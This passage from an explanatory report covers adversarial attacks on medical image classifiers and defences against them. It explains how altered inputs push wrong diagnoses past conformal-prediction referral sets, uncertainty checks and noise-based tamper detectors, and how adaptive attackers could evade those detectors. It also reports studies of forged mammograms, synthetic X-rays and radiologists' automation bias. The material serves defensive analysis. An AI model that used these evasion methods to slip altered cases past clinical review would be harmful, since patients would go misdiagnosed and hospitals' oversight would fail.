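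A higher starting entropy may not help with referral, which depends on how cases compare. Suppose a second mammogram is more ambiguous, and only 60% of women with images like it have cancer. The formula gives it a probability of 0.56, which an attacker can raise to 0.76. The clearer image gets only 0.74 without an attack, so any threshold that lets it through without referral would let the altered one through too. Rescaling the probabilities to correct the underconfidence wouldn't help, because it preserves their order. A small β does protect the hospital, and adversarial training probably makes β smaller, but the theorem doesn't show by how much.

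The theory also assumes two labels and a training process that reaches equilibrium. Ledda and colleagues present it as a guide, not a full account, but its main prediction fits their experiments well. On unaltered images, 21 of the 23 networks were underconfident. When attacks lowered the networks' uncertainty, nine were overconfident, the worst by an average of 28 percentage points.

Underconfidence also sends correctly classified cases to review when nobody is attacking. The CIFAR-10 network with the smallest reliable span was right on 86% of unaltered images, but its average confidence was only about 47%. A rule such as "refer anything below 90%" would refer at least nearly half of its images, although it misclassified only 14%. A hospital could set a lower threshold, but that would also make it easier for an attacker to get a misclassified case past the rule.

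### Foreign inputs made to look familiar

An attacker can also disguise an input from outside the model's domain. To test this, Ledda and colleagues mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with 800 foreign images and used entropy to tell them apart. The foreign images were either handwritten digits or photographs from ten classes the networks had not been trained on. The attack altered only the foreign images to make the networks more certain about them. The table gives the AUC for six of the adversarially trained networks.

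| Foreign images | Networks | AUC before attack | AUC under attack (8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs of new classes | Five networks | 0.82–0.84 | 0.64–0.68 |
| Photographs of new classes | Network with the largest span | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| Handwritten digits | Five networks | 0.60–0.78 | 0.54–0.75 |
| Handwritten digits | Network with the largest span | 0.94 | 0.91 |

An AUC of 0.35 means the network usually scored the disguised photographs as more familiar than genuine ones. Before the attack, this network was as good as any of the six at recognising new classes and by far the best at recognising digits. A developer who chose a domain check by its performance on unaltered images could have picked this one.

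Ledda and colleagues regard the other results as a clear sign of robustness. In their earlier work on undefended models, even small changes to an unfamiliar image could make a model more certain about it than about any familiar one. But attacks still removed about half of the defended networks' advantage over guessing on new classes, and some of these networks could barely recognise digits even without an attack. The tests used only entropy, so they don't show whether checks based on a network's internal features would resist attacks better.

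### How an attack breaks the conformal guarantee

Conformal prediction's mathematical guarantee can fail under attack because it assumes that the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores. An attacker who raises the correct label's score makes a high rank more likely, so the correct label drops out of the prediction set more often than it should.

Suppose the calibration cases give a threshold of 0.62, so the set includes every label with a probability of at least 38%. The model gives a woman with cancer a 45% probability of cancer and a 55% probability of no cancer. Both labels go into the set, and the hospital refers her to a radiologist. An attacker then lowers the model's probability of cancer to 35%. The score for "cancer" rises from 0.55 to 0.65, above the threshold. Only "no cancer" remains in the set, so the hospital no longer has a reason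 to refer her.

Robust versions restore the guarantee by allowing for the worst the attacker can do. If a change of size ε can alter a score by at most Lε, for some constant L, the hospital can subtract Lε from every score before comparing it with the threshold q. This is the same as raising the threshold:

robust set = all labels y with s(x, y) ≤ q + Lε

For the linear mammogram model described earlier, a change of size ε in the L2 norm moves the logit by at most ε and the probability by at most ε/4, so L is 1/4. With a budget of 0.4, Lε is 0.1 and the threshold rises from 0.62 to 0.72. The woman's altered score of 0.65 is now below the threshold, so "cancer" returns to the set and she sees a radiologist.

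The higher threshold makes some sets larger whether or not anyone has attacked the system. Before, a patient got both labels only if the more likely one had a probability of 62% or less. The limit is now 72%, so every patient between those figures also needs a review. The guarantee is still only an average over all patients, as with ordinary conformal prediction.

### Set size and computing cost

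A small L keeps the sets small, but computing its exact value for an ordinary deep network is impractical, and the easily computed upper bounds are very loose. In *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) therefore train networks whose layers limit how fast the output can change. L is known from the design, so robust prediction takes almost no extra computation to run.

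Other methods work with more kinds of network but need much more computation. Randomised smoothing averages the score over many noisy copies of each image. Formal verification bounds the score directly, but Massena and colleagues report that the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of neurons and layers, and they couldn't run it on ImageNet. On that dataset, they compared their own method with CAS, a smoothing method they considered the best competitor, which used 1,024 noisy copies per image. Both methods aimed to include the correct label at least 90% of the time.

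| Method | Average labels in the set, out of 1,000 | Sets containing the correct label | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAS (smoothing) | 1,000 | 100% | 7.92 s |
| Limited network | 111 | 97.4% | 0.012 s |

CAS returned every label for every image, so its sets were valid but useless. Sets of 111 labels are a great improvement, but few doctors could use a list of 111 diagnoses. The two methods also used different networks, so the comparison is between whole systems rather than the methods alone.

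The budget was only 0.02 in the L2 norm. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an attacker could change one pixel by about five grey levels, or every pixel by too little for an 8-bit image to record. The guarantee also doesn't cover L∞ attacks. A mammogram system with two labels would have much smaller sets, but at a realistic budget most of them might contain both labels.

A hospital that doesn't want larger sets could keep its ordinary ones and measure how far an attack could lower their coverage, the share that contain the correct label. Massena and colleagues do this by checking scores against a lowered threshold rather than a raised one. With a threshold of 0.62 and Lε = 0.1, a correct label with a score of 0.52 or less will stay in the set under any attack within the budget. If 84% of a separate group of patients have correct labels with scores that low, coverage under attack will be at least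 84%, minus an allowance for sampling error. These patients must not be the ones used to set the threshold. Massena and colleagues found that two earlier papers had made a subtle mistake of this kind, which undermined their guarantees.

### Calibrating on attacked cases

A developer can avoid needing L by attacking the calibration cases before computing the threshold. If new patients' images have been attacked in the same way, their scores are exchangeable with the calibration scores again. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, analyse the case where the hospital doesn't know how strong the attack will be.

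They show that a stronger attack on the calibration cases raises coverage. For a chosen tolerance, such as coverage between 87% and 93% when the target is 90%, they derive the range of attack strengths over which coverage stays within it. The approximate width of that range is

tolerance / (rate at which the model's probability changes × density of scores near the threshold)

With a tolerance of 0.03, a rate of 2 and a density of 0.5, the range is 0.03 wide. If the rate fell to 1, the range would be 0.06 wide. Calibrating on a stronger attack moves the range towards stronger attacks but doesn't widen it, so a hospital that prepares for a strong attack may get oversized sets when there is no attack. Qian and Xing also report that adversarial training produced smaller sets under attack, which benefits referral more directly than underconfidence does. However, their analysis assumes small changes,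 and their experiments used only a one-step attack.

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (Li, 2026) tests the same idea on network security alerts, where a language model assigns network traffic one or more of five labels and passes doubtful cases to an analyst. The target was 95% coverage. On one dataset, random changes to the features an attacker can control reduced coverage to 39%. Calibrating on data with the same kind of random changes restored it to 95%, but the average prediction set then contained 4.2 of the five labels. If every alert with more than one label in its set went to the analyst, the analyst would have to review almost every alert.

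The sets were large because the changes had destroyed information that the model needed. The model ranked the correct label first for only 32% of the altered cases, and a better threshold wouldn't improve that ranking. On another dataset, the correct label was always among the model's top two, and the sets usually contained a single label. Whether calibration gives a useful warning therefore depends on how accurate the model remains under attack.

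Overall coverage can hide failures on rare classes. In Li's tests, overall coverage was close to the target, but the prediction sets contained the correct label for as few as 48% of cases in one rare class. Using a separate threshold for each class raised this to 98% but made the sets larger.

These tests used random changes. Coverage stayed near 95% when an attacker prepared changes on a substitute model. An attacker who could query the real model's score and choose changes accordingly did more damage, and coverage fell short of the target by 7.5 percentage points for one language model and 19 for another. The guarantee covered only attacks that resembled the calibration data.

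Li defends against this stronger attacker by removing every feature the attacker can change, along with anything computed from those features. The prediction set then can't change, whatever the attacker knows. In 180 attack attempts, the remaining features stayed identical every time, but the model's accuracy on ordinary traffic was 7 to 14 percentage points lower. Removing only the features the attacker controlled directly left a gap in coverage of 0.5 to 1 point. In a medical record, the equivalent mistake would be to remove a patient's weight but keep the body mass index.

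This could work for a model that combines laboratory results with a patient's questionnaire answers, if the hospital can secure the laboratory. It wouldn't work for a mammogram model, because an attacker who can change one pixel can usually change all of them.

### Detecting altered medical images

Another approach is to look for signs of tampering. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, propose a simple detector for radiology and other medical images:

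1. Run the model on the image.
2. Add a small amount of random noise and run the model again. Repeat this eight times and take the median.
3. Flag the image if the prediction has changed by more than a threshold, set at two standard deviations of the change that noise causes in clean images.

The method adds noise to each image, which is meant to hardly affect a genuine image but disrupt a carefully designed alteration, so that the prediction moves back towards the correct class. The tests covered chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of the retina, with three networks and four common attacks. On average, the method flagged 94.8% of altered images and 3.0% of clean ones. Its detection rate for altered images ranged from 81.7% to 99.8%, and the paper's abstract gives the 99.8% figure.

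These averages exclude images that the model already got wrong and attacks that failed. For one chest X-ray model, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also counted those cases, and the detector flagged 86.1% of 624 images. That figure somewhat understates the detector's usefulness, since a failed attack does no harm. But an image that the model misreads without an attack is still dangerous, and this detector isn't designed to find it. Of the 429 images on which the model was most clearly right, the detector flagged 98.0%.

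When attacks are rare, even a 3% false alarm rate can make most flags false. If 400 of 100,000 mammograms had been altered and the detector matched its average performance in these tests, it would flag about 379 of those 400 along with nearly 3,000 genuine images, so only about one flag in nine would be correct.

More importantly, it is unclear whether the detector would work against an attacker who knew about it. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska claim that nobody can build such an adaptive attack, because an alteration that survives noise is difficult to make, but they didn't try to build one. Their attacks also stopped as soon as the model's label changed, though an attacker who wanted the wrong label to last would have no reason to stop there. The altered images were therefore probably only just across the decision boundary, where a little noise could easily push them back.

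There is already evidence that such images exist. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, described earlier, concerns altered images that keep their wrong label throughout a certified region, even though its classifier adds noise to every image. The linear mammogram model also shows that noise doesn't always cancel an attack. The detector's usual noise, which has a standard deviation of 0.03, moves the logit by about 0.03 whether or not someone has altered the image. An altered image with a logit of −0.5 would stay at about −0.5, so the detector would miss it.

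Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska concede that noise wouldn't remove a whole patch added to an image, but they argue that people would easily see one on a radiological scan. Mirsky and colleagues deceived three radiologists with tumours they added to CT scans, so a large local change isn't necessarily easy to see.

Earlier methods give little reason to accept such a claim without testing it. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska note that attackers can adapt to a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features are from those of the training data, and can get around detectors that rely on an extra trained model. Several of the defences for medical images that Loughzali and colleagues tested also failed against attacks that took them into account. In Li's experiments, a defence that looked sound against indirect attacks failed when the attacker could query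 the model's score. The radiology detector has so far faced only attackers who ignored it, so a hospital can't assume that it would stop one who knew how it worked.

### Signals based on the decision boundary

Signals based on the decision boundary share this weakness. The radiology detector resembles Bell and colleagues' test of persistence, and their attacks weren't designed to produce persistent images either. Comparing a case with its neighbours is also vulnerable when it uses the network's own features, because the attacker can change those by changing the image.

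A certified radius allows a stronger rule, under which the system refers every image whose certified radius is at most the attacker's budget ε. Suppose an attack within that budget turns a correct answer into a wrong one. The original image is within ε of the altered one and on the other side of the boundary, so the altered image must be within ε of the boundary. Its certified radius can't be larger than that distance, so the system refers it. This holds for every attack within the budget, including an adaptive one. In the linear mammogram model, an attacker with an L2 budget of 0.3 could lower an image's logit from 0.2 to −0.1. The label would change, but the image would still go to a radiologist because its new margin of 0.1 is below 0.3.

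The rule works for any model, but a fragile model would refer almost every case. Based on the certified accuracies given earlier, Mao and colleagues' certified networks would refer up to 36% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs at a budget of 2/255 and up to 65% at 8/255. Their adversarially trained networks would refer nearly all of them, because the verifier could complete almost no proofs for those networks. A hospital that used the warning to make up for a model's lack of robustness would therefore still need a fairly robust model to get a guaranteed warning without overwhelming its reviewers.

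The guarantee also doesn't cover images that the model already gets wrong. Suppose a woman has cancer but the model gives her image a logit of −0.1, which means "no cancer". Her margin is 0.1, so the system refers her. With the same budget of 0.3, an attacker can move the logit to −0.4, and the margin is then large enough that the system accepts the wrong answer without review. The label doesn't change, as in the attack that Galil and El-Yaniv described. Raising the referral threshold to 0.6 would catch this image but not one that started at −0.4. The digital signature described earlier would reveal the change in both cases.

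## What human reviewers catch and what regulators require

In decision support a person makes the final decision, so some people conclude that the model doesn't need to be robust. If an attacker makes a mammogram model miss a cancer, the radiologist might notice the tampering, or might suspect nothing but still see the tumour and overrule the model. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly in separate experiments.

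### Forged mammograms

*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) used 4,346 mammogram images from 1,284 women screened at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center between 2007 and 2014. Biopsies had confirmed cancer in 366 of the women. The other 918 had negative results and stayed negative for at least a year. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the data and kept 10% for testing.

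They also trained two image generators. One inserted apparent cancer into images of healthy breasts, and the other removed the cancer from images that showed it. The table gives the results on the test images.

| Real images | Classified correctly | Of these, classifier's answer changed after alteration |
|---|---|---|
| 74 with cancer | 44 (59.5%) | 42 (95.5%) |
| 364 without cancer | 319 (87.6%) | 209 (65.5%) |
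| All 438 | 363 (82.9%) | 251 (69.1%) |

Five breast imaging specialists then took part in five sessions:

1. They looked at 100 real images, knowing that they were real.
2. They judged another 100 real images without knowing whether any were fake.
3. They judged 436 images, half of them altered.
4. They studied 100 training examples, each with a real image, its altered version and the difference between the two.
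5. They judged 440 new images, half of them altered.

They could judge each image real or not real, or say they were unsure. The table shows the share they judged correctly.

| Reader's experience | Session 2, real | Session 3, real | Session 3, altered | Session 5, real | Session 5, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 89% | 94% | 29% | 85% | 30% |
| 13 years | 60% | 65% | 51% | 49% | 65% |
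| 12 years | 92% | 100% | 35% | 97% | 51% |
| 7 years | 60% | 94% | 71% | 95% | 70% |
| Under 1 year | 53% | 61% | 44% | 65% | 27% |

Before the training session, the readers recognised between 29% and 71% of the altered images. Neither experience nor spending longer on each image gave a clear advantage. The reader with 14 years of experience found the fewest altered images, and the reader who found the most was also the fastest, finishing all 436 images in 51 minutes.

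The training had little overall effect. On average, the readers correctly identified 49% of altered images after training, up from 46%, and 78% of real images, down from 83%. The reader with 13 years of experience caught more forgeries afterwards but also rejected more genuine images, so she may simply have become more suspicious. Only the reader with 12 years of experience clearly improved, and the least experienced reader got much worse at spotting forgeries. Zhou and colleagues still hope that better training would work, which is possible because theirs consisted of looking at examples without any explanation.

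Session 2 is closest to normal hospital conditions, where nearly every image is genuine. Three of the five readers failed to recognise at least 40% of the genuine images as real. In a clinic they would have had the patient's history and earlier mammograms, but they would also have been looking for cancer, whereas in the experiment they looked only for fakes.

### What the forgeries changed

The readers didn't make a diagnosis, so the study can't show how many patients they would have misdiagnosed. If a radiologist failed to notice that someone had erased a tumour, there might be nothing left in the image to diagnose.

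The classifier may also have classified the forged images as the forger intended. Zhou and colleagues labelled each altered image by what it was meant to show, "cancer" if the generator had inserted a tumour and "no cancer" if it had removed one. Against these labels, the classifier's AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.82 on real images, so it was better at telling forged cancers from forged healthy breasts than real cancers from real healthy breasts. On a second set of forgeries, at a lower resolution, its AUC was 0.79.

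If the classifier did read the forgeries as intended, adversarial training wouldn't have helped, for the same reason it wouldn't have helped with the CT scans that Mirsky and colleagues altered. The classifier might instead have responded to traces left by the generators, which would be a weakness in the model. To find out which had happened, the researchers would have needed radiologists to diagnose the forged images as well as judge whether they were real. If the radiologists had reached the same diagnoses as the classifier, the remedy would be to protect the images.

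Zhou and colleagues expect a specialist to catch faint pixel changes more easily, because the model's answer will contradict what the image shows. This is the best argument for relying on the radiologist, but it holds only if the radiologist forms an independent opinion.

### Synthetic chest X-rays

It is now possible to forge a medical image without training a generator. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, used two general-purpose image models, one from OpenAI and one from Google, through their ordinary programming interfaces. They gave each model a patient's age and sex and the findings from a real radiology report. In half the cases, they also gave the model a normal X-ray of someone of the same sex and similar age to edit.

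Four radiologists judged the resulting 1,280 synthetic X-rays, mixed with 320 real ones. They recognised 45.0% of the synthetic images and accepted 92.4% of the real ones. The radiologists caught 34.0% of the fakes made by editing a normal X-ray and 56.1% of those generated from text alone. They picked out the fake about 80% of the time when they saw a real X-ray beside an edited one they had missed, but a hospital rarely has a real image to compare with a suspected fake.

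Synthetic images made up 80% of the set, far more than any hospital would receive. If 400 of 100,000 X-rays were synthetic and the radiologists performed as they did here, they would correctly flag about 180 and wrongly flag nearly 7,600 genuine ones. Only about one in 43 of the flagged X-rays would be synthetic.

Radiologists are also less likely to notice fakes when nobody has told them to look. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a study in which 17 radiologists first rated the technical quality of X-rays without knowing the study's purpose. When researchers asked the radiologists whether they had noticed anything unusual, only 41% identified AI-generated images. Once they knew the set contained fakes, their average accuracy was 75%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Tordjman (2026) reports 70% accuracy on a second set, made with a generator designed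 for chest X-rays.

These studies are evidence about how well radiologists recognise fakes. They did not test whether a diagnostic model reads fakes correctly, so they do not show whether adversarial training helps.

### Proving where an image came from

A digital signature can replace the radiologist's judgement of whether an image is genuine. When a scanner takes an image, it computes a hash, a short code that depends on every pixel, and signs it with a secret key. Another computer can later recompute the hash and check the signature with the matching public key. If someone has changed even one pixel, the check fails. The check detects inserted tumours and invisible pixel changes equally well, however much the attacker knows about the model.

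RSNA also mentions linking each signature to the technologist who took the image and embedding invisible watermarks. Wang and colleagues add logs of image transfers and audits of the metadata in DICOM files, the standard format for medical images. These records could help a hospital find out when a change happened and who had access.

Legitimate compression or resizing also changes an image's hash, so the hospital would have to check the signature on the original and then protect every computer that processes the image before the model reads it. A valid signature shows only that the image hasn't changed since the scanner signed it, so a dishonest clinic with its own scanner could scan one patient and submit the image under another's name. If patients photograph their own skin, a hospital can't assume that their phones sign the pictures.

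### Following wrong advice

Even with a genuine image, a radiologist may follow the model when it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. These were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct rating.

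| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences are very large, but they compare good advice with bad advice rather than with no advice, so some of each gap could come from correct suggestions helping. A wrong rating also isn't always a missed cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the researchers only simulated the AI system.

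In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) compared reading with and without a commercial system. Ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then read them again with the system six weeks later. On the 14 cancers in the set that the system had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the system to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second.

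An attacker who changed the system's output from "cancer" to "no cancer" would create a similar situation, because the system would not flag a tumour that was still visible. The radiologist making the decision would then be a weaker safeguard than the same radiologist working without the system. The size of the effect might differ, because cancers that a system misses without an attack are probably harder to see than average, whereas an attacker could also suppress the warning about an obvious tumour. The study included only 14 missed cancers, and the system erred in 47% of its cases, so it can't establish a rate for ordinary screening.

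False alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 cases where the system wrongly marked something suspicious, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers marked as suspicious without the system. With it, only two did, even though it displayed three false prompts, scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. The readers may have found such low scores reassuring.

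False alarms from AI can mislead less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI had falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so 19 times in each condition.

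Reviewers can read a case correctly and still make the wrong decision. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested how trainee radiologists responded to wrong risk estimates from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases where the trainees had chosen the right BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate.

Some clinicians rely too little on AI. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that dermatologists mostly kept to their own judgement. They kept their answer in 487 of the 569 cases where they were right and the AI was wrong, but adopted the AI's answer in only 139 of the 1,384 cases where the reverse was true. The advice therefore corrected 139 errors and caused 82. People this sceptical would resist many attacks but get little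 benefit from the system.

The harm from wrong advice depends on the people receiving it and the task. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that correct feedback raised the accuracy of people reading X-rays by 13.4 percentage points, while wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8. At those rates, the feedback would improve average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 26% of the time. This favours using such a system in ordinary conditions, but an attacker who can choose the patient can do harm without lowering average accuracy.

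### Whether showing uncertainty helps

If people trust a model too much, showing its uncertainty might make them more careful. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial with 30 pharmacists. The pharmacists compared photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images and decided whether each bottle held the right drug. Each pharmacist did 100 checks alone and 100 with AI. Half saw only the AI's advice, while the other half also saw a chart of its predicted probabilities. The table shows how often they made the right decision.

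| Situation | No AI | Advice only | Advice with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI correctly rejects the wrong drug | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| AI wrongly approves the wrong drug | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| AI correctly approves the right drug | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| AI wrongly rejects the right drug | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| All checks | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that showing uncertainty protected pharmacists from wrongly approving a drug. But each pharmacist saw only two cases where that mistake was possible, so each group of 15 made 30 such decisions. The percentages correspond to 25 correct decisions with the chart and 23 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The evidence about false alarms is stronger, because each pharmacist saw 16. The chart helped with these, although both groups still did worse than pharmacists working alone.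 Across all the checks, the group that saw the uncertainty did slightly worse than the group that saw only the advice.

In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts looked at images of blood cells with a model's prediction and an uncertainty score, and agreed with a wrong prediction in 12 of 30 responses. Some of the wrong predictions had misleadingly low uncertainty scores. Many errors remained even with the scores, but the study can't show whether the scores reduced the number of errors because it had no comparison group without them.

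Heatmaps that mark the regions behind a prediction are another option. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, researchers had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI advice, and then with advice and heatmaps. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's suggested ratings by one category. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues found automation bias in 36.1% of the altered cases without heatmaps and about 17% with them. The heatmaps always came last, so practice could explain some of the improvement.

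These aids also depend on the model having something useful to display. The UK readers' system attached a score to each prompt, but a cancer it missed had no prompt and so no score. An attacker could make the model confidently wrong, and the display would then show low uncertainty and encourage the radiologist to accept the error.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have human oversight (Article 14) and to be accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks (Article 15), so oversight can't substitute for a robust model. As adopted, the Act classifies AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device, and it also classifies systems that triage emergency patients as high-risk.

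Article 14 requires developers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. But Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a system could meet the article's wording even if its users performed like the UK readers.

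Article 15 treats accidents and attacks differently. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its environment. The paragraph on cybersecurity covers attacks and requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". These must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples.

The wording on attacks best fits the view that robustness should match the conditions of use. A developer could argue that signed images and a secure network are appropriate for a hospital's mammogram model, while a public skin-cancer app needs a more robust model. The word "detect" also allows for flagging altered inputs. The wording on accidents is closer to a general requirement, because it doesn't depend on anyone having a motive to attack.

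Neither article sets a numerical threshold. Developers must state the system's accuracy and its tested levels of robustness and cybersecurity in the instructions. The European Commission is supposed to encourage the development of benchmarks. A hospital could therefore compare two products' published results, but would have no legal minimum to check them against.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the change took effect on 27 July 2026.

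### US rules

US law gives some weight to human review. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision support software doesn't count as a medical device if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so a mammogram model is a device however closely a radiologist supervises it.

Since 2023, companies applying to sell a device that can connect to the internet have had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both a plan for dealing with security vulnerabilities and reasonable assurance that the device is secure. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance, updated in 2025, recommends a threat model, security testing and checks on the integrity of incoming data.

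The FDA's guidance advises companies to assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness, because past data can't reliably predict how often attacks will occur. In the calculations described earlier, by contrast, the value of adversarial training depended on the attack rate. Under the FDA's approach, a company couldn't dismiss a weakness just because nobody has recorded an attack on a clinical model.

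The FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, published in January 2025, lists altered inputs, data poisoning and model theft among the threats companies should consider. Neither document specifies a perturbation budget or a minimum accuracy under attack. FDA guidance is also not binding. Both documents come closest to the approach of matching robustness to the conditions of use, since the threat model determines which attacks matter.

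### Voluntary standards

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues gives developers and regulators a common vocabulary for attacks and defences. It also discusses the limits of adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. It sets no threshold and leaves organisations to decide how to balance robustness against accuracy for each use, so it is again closest to the conditions-of-use view.

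*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is a German catalogue for developers and auditors. It groups robustness, error interception and uncertainty estimates under reliability, with safety and security as a separate category. An assessment starts by determining how much protection the application needs, because the right criteria depend heavily on how people will use it. The catalogue therefore combines the conditions-of-use view with flagging.

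ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks, uses methods that are closest to the worst-case view. Its first part, a technical report from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical tests. The second part, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods to prove properties such as stability, meaning that the output stays the same throughout a chosen range of inputs.

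The series doesn't set that range, so the result depends on the range the developer chooses. The linear mammogram model's answer for one woman was provably stable at a budget of 0.004 per pixel but would fail the same test at 0.006.
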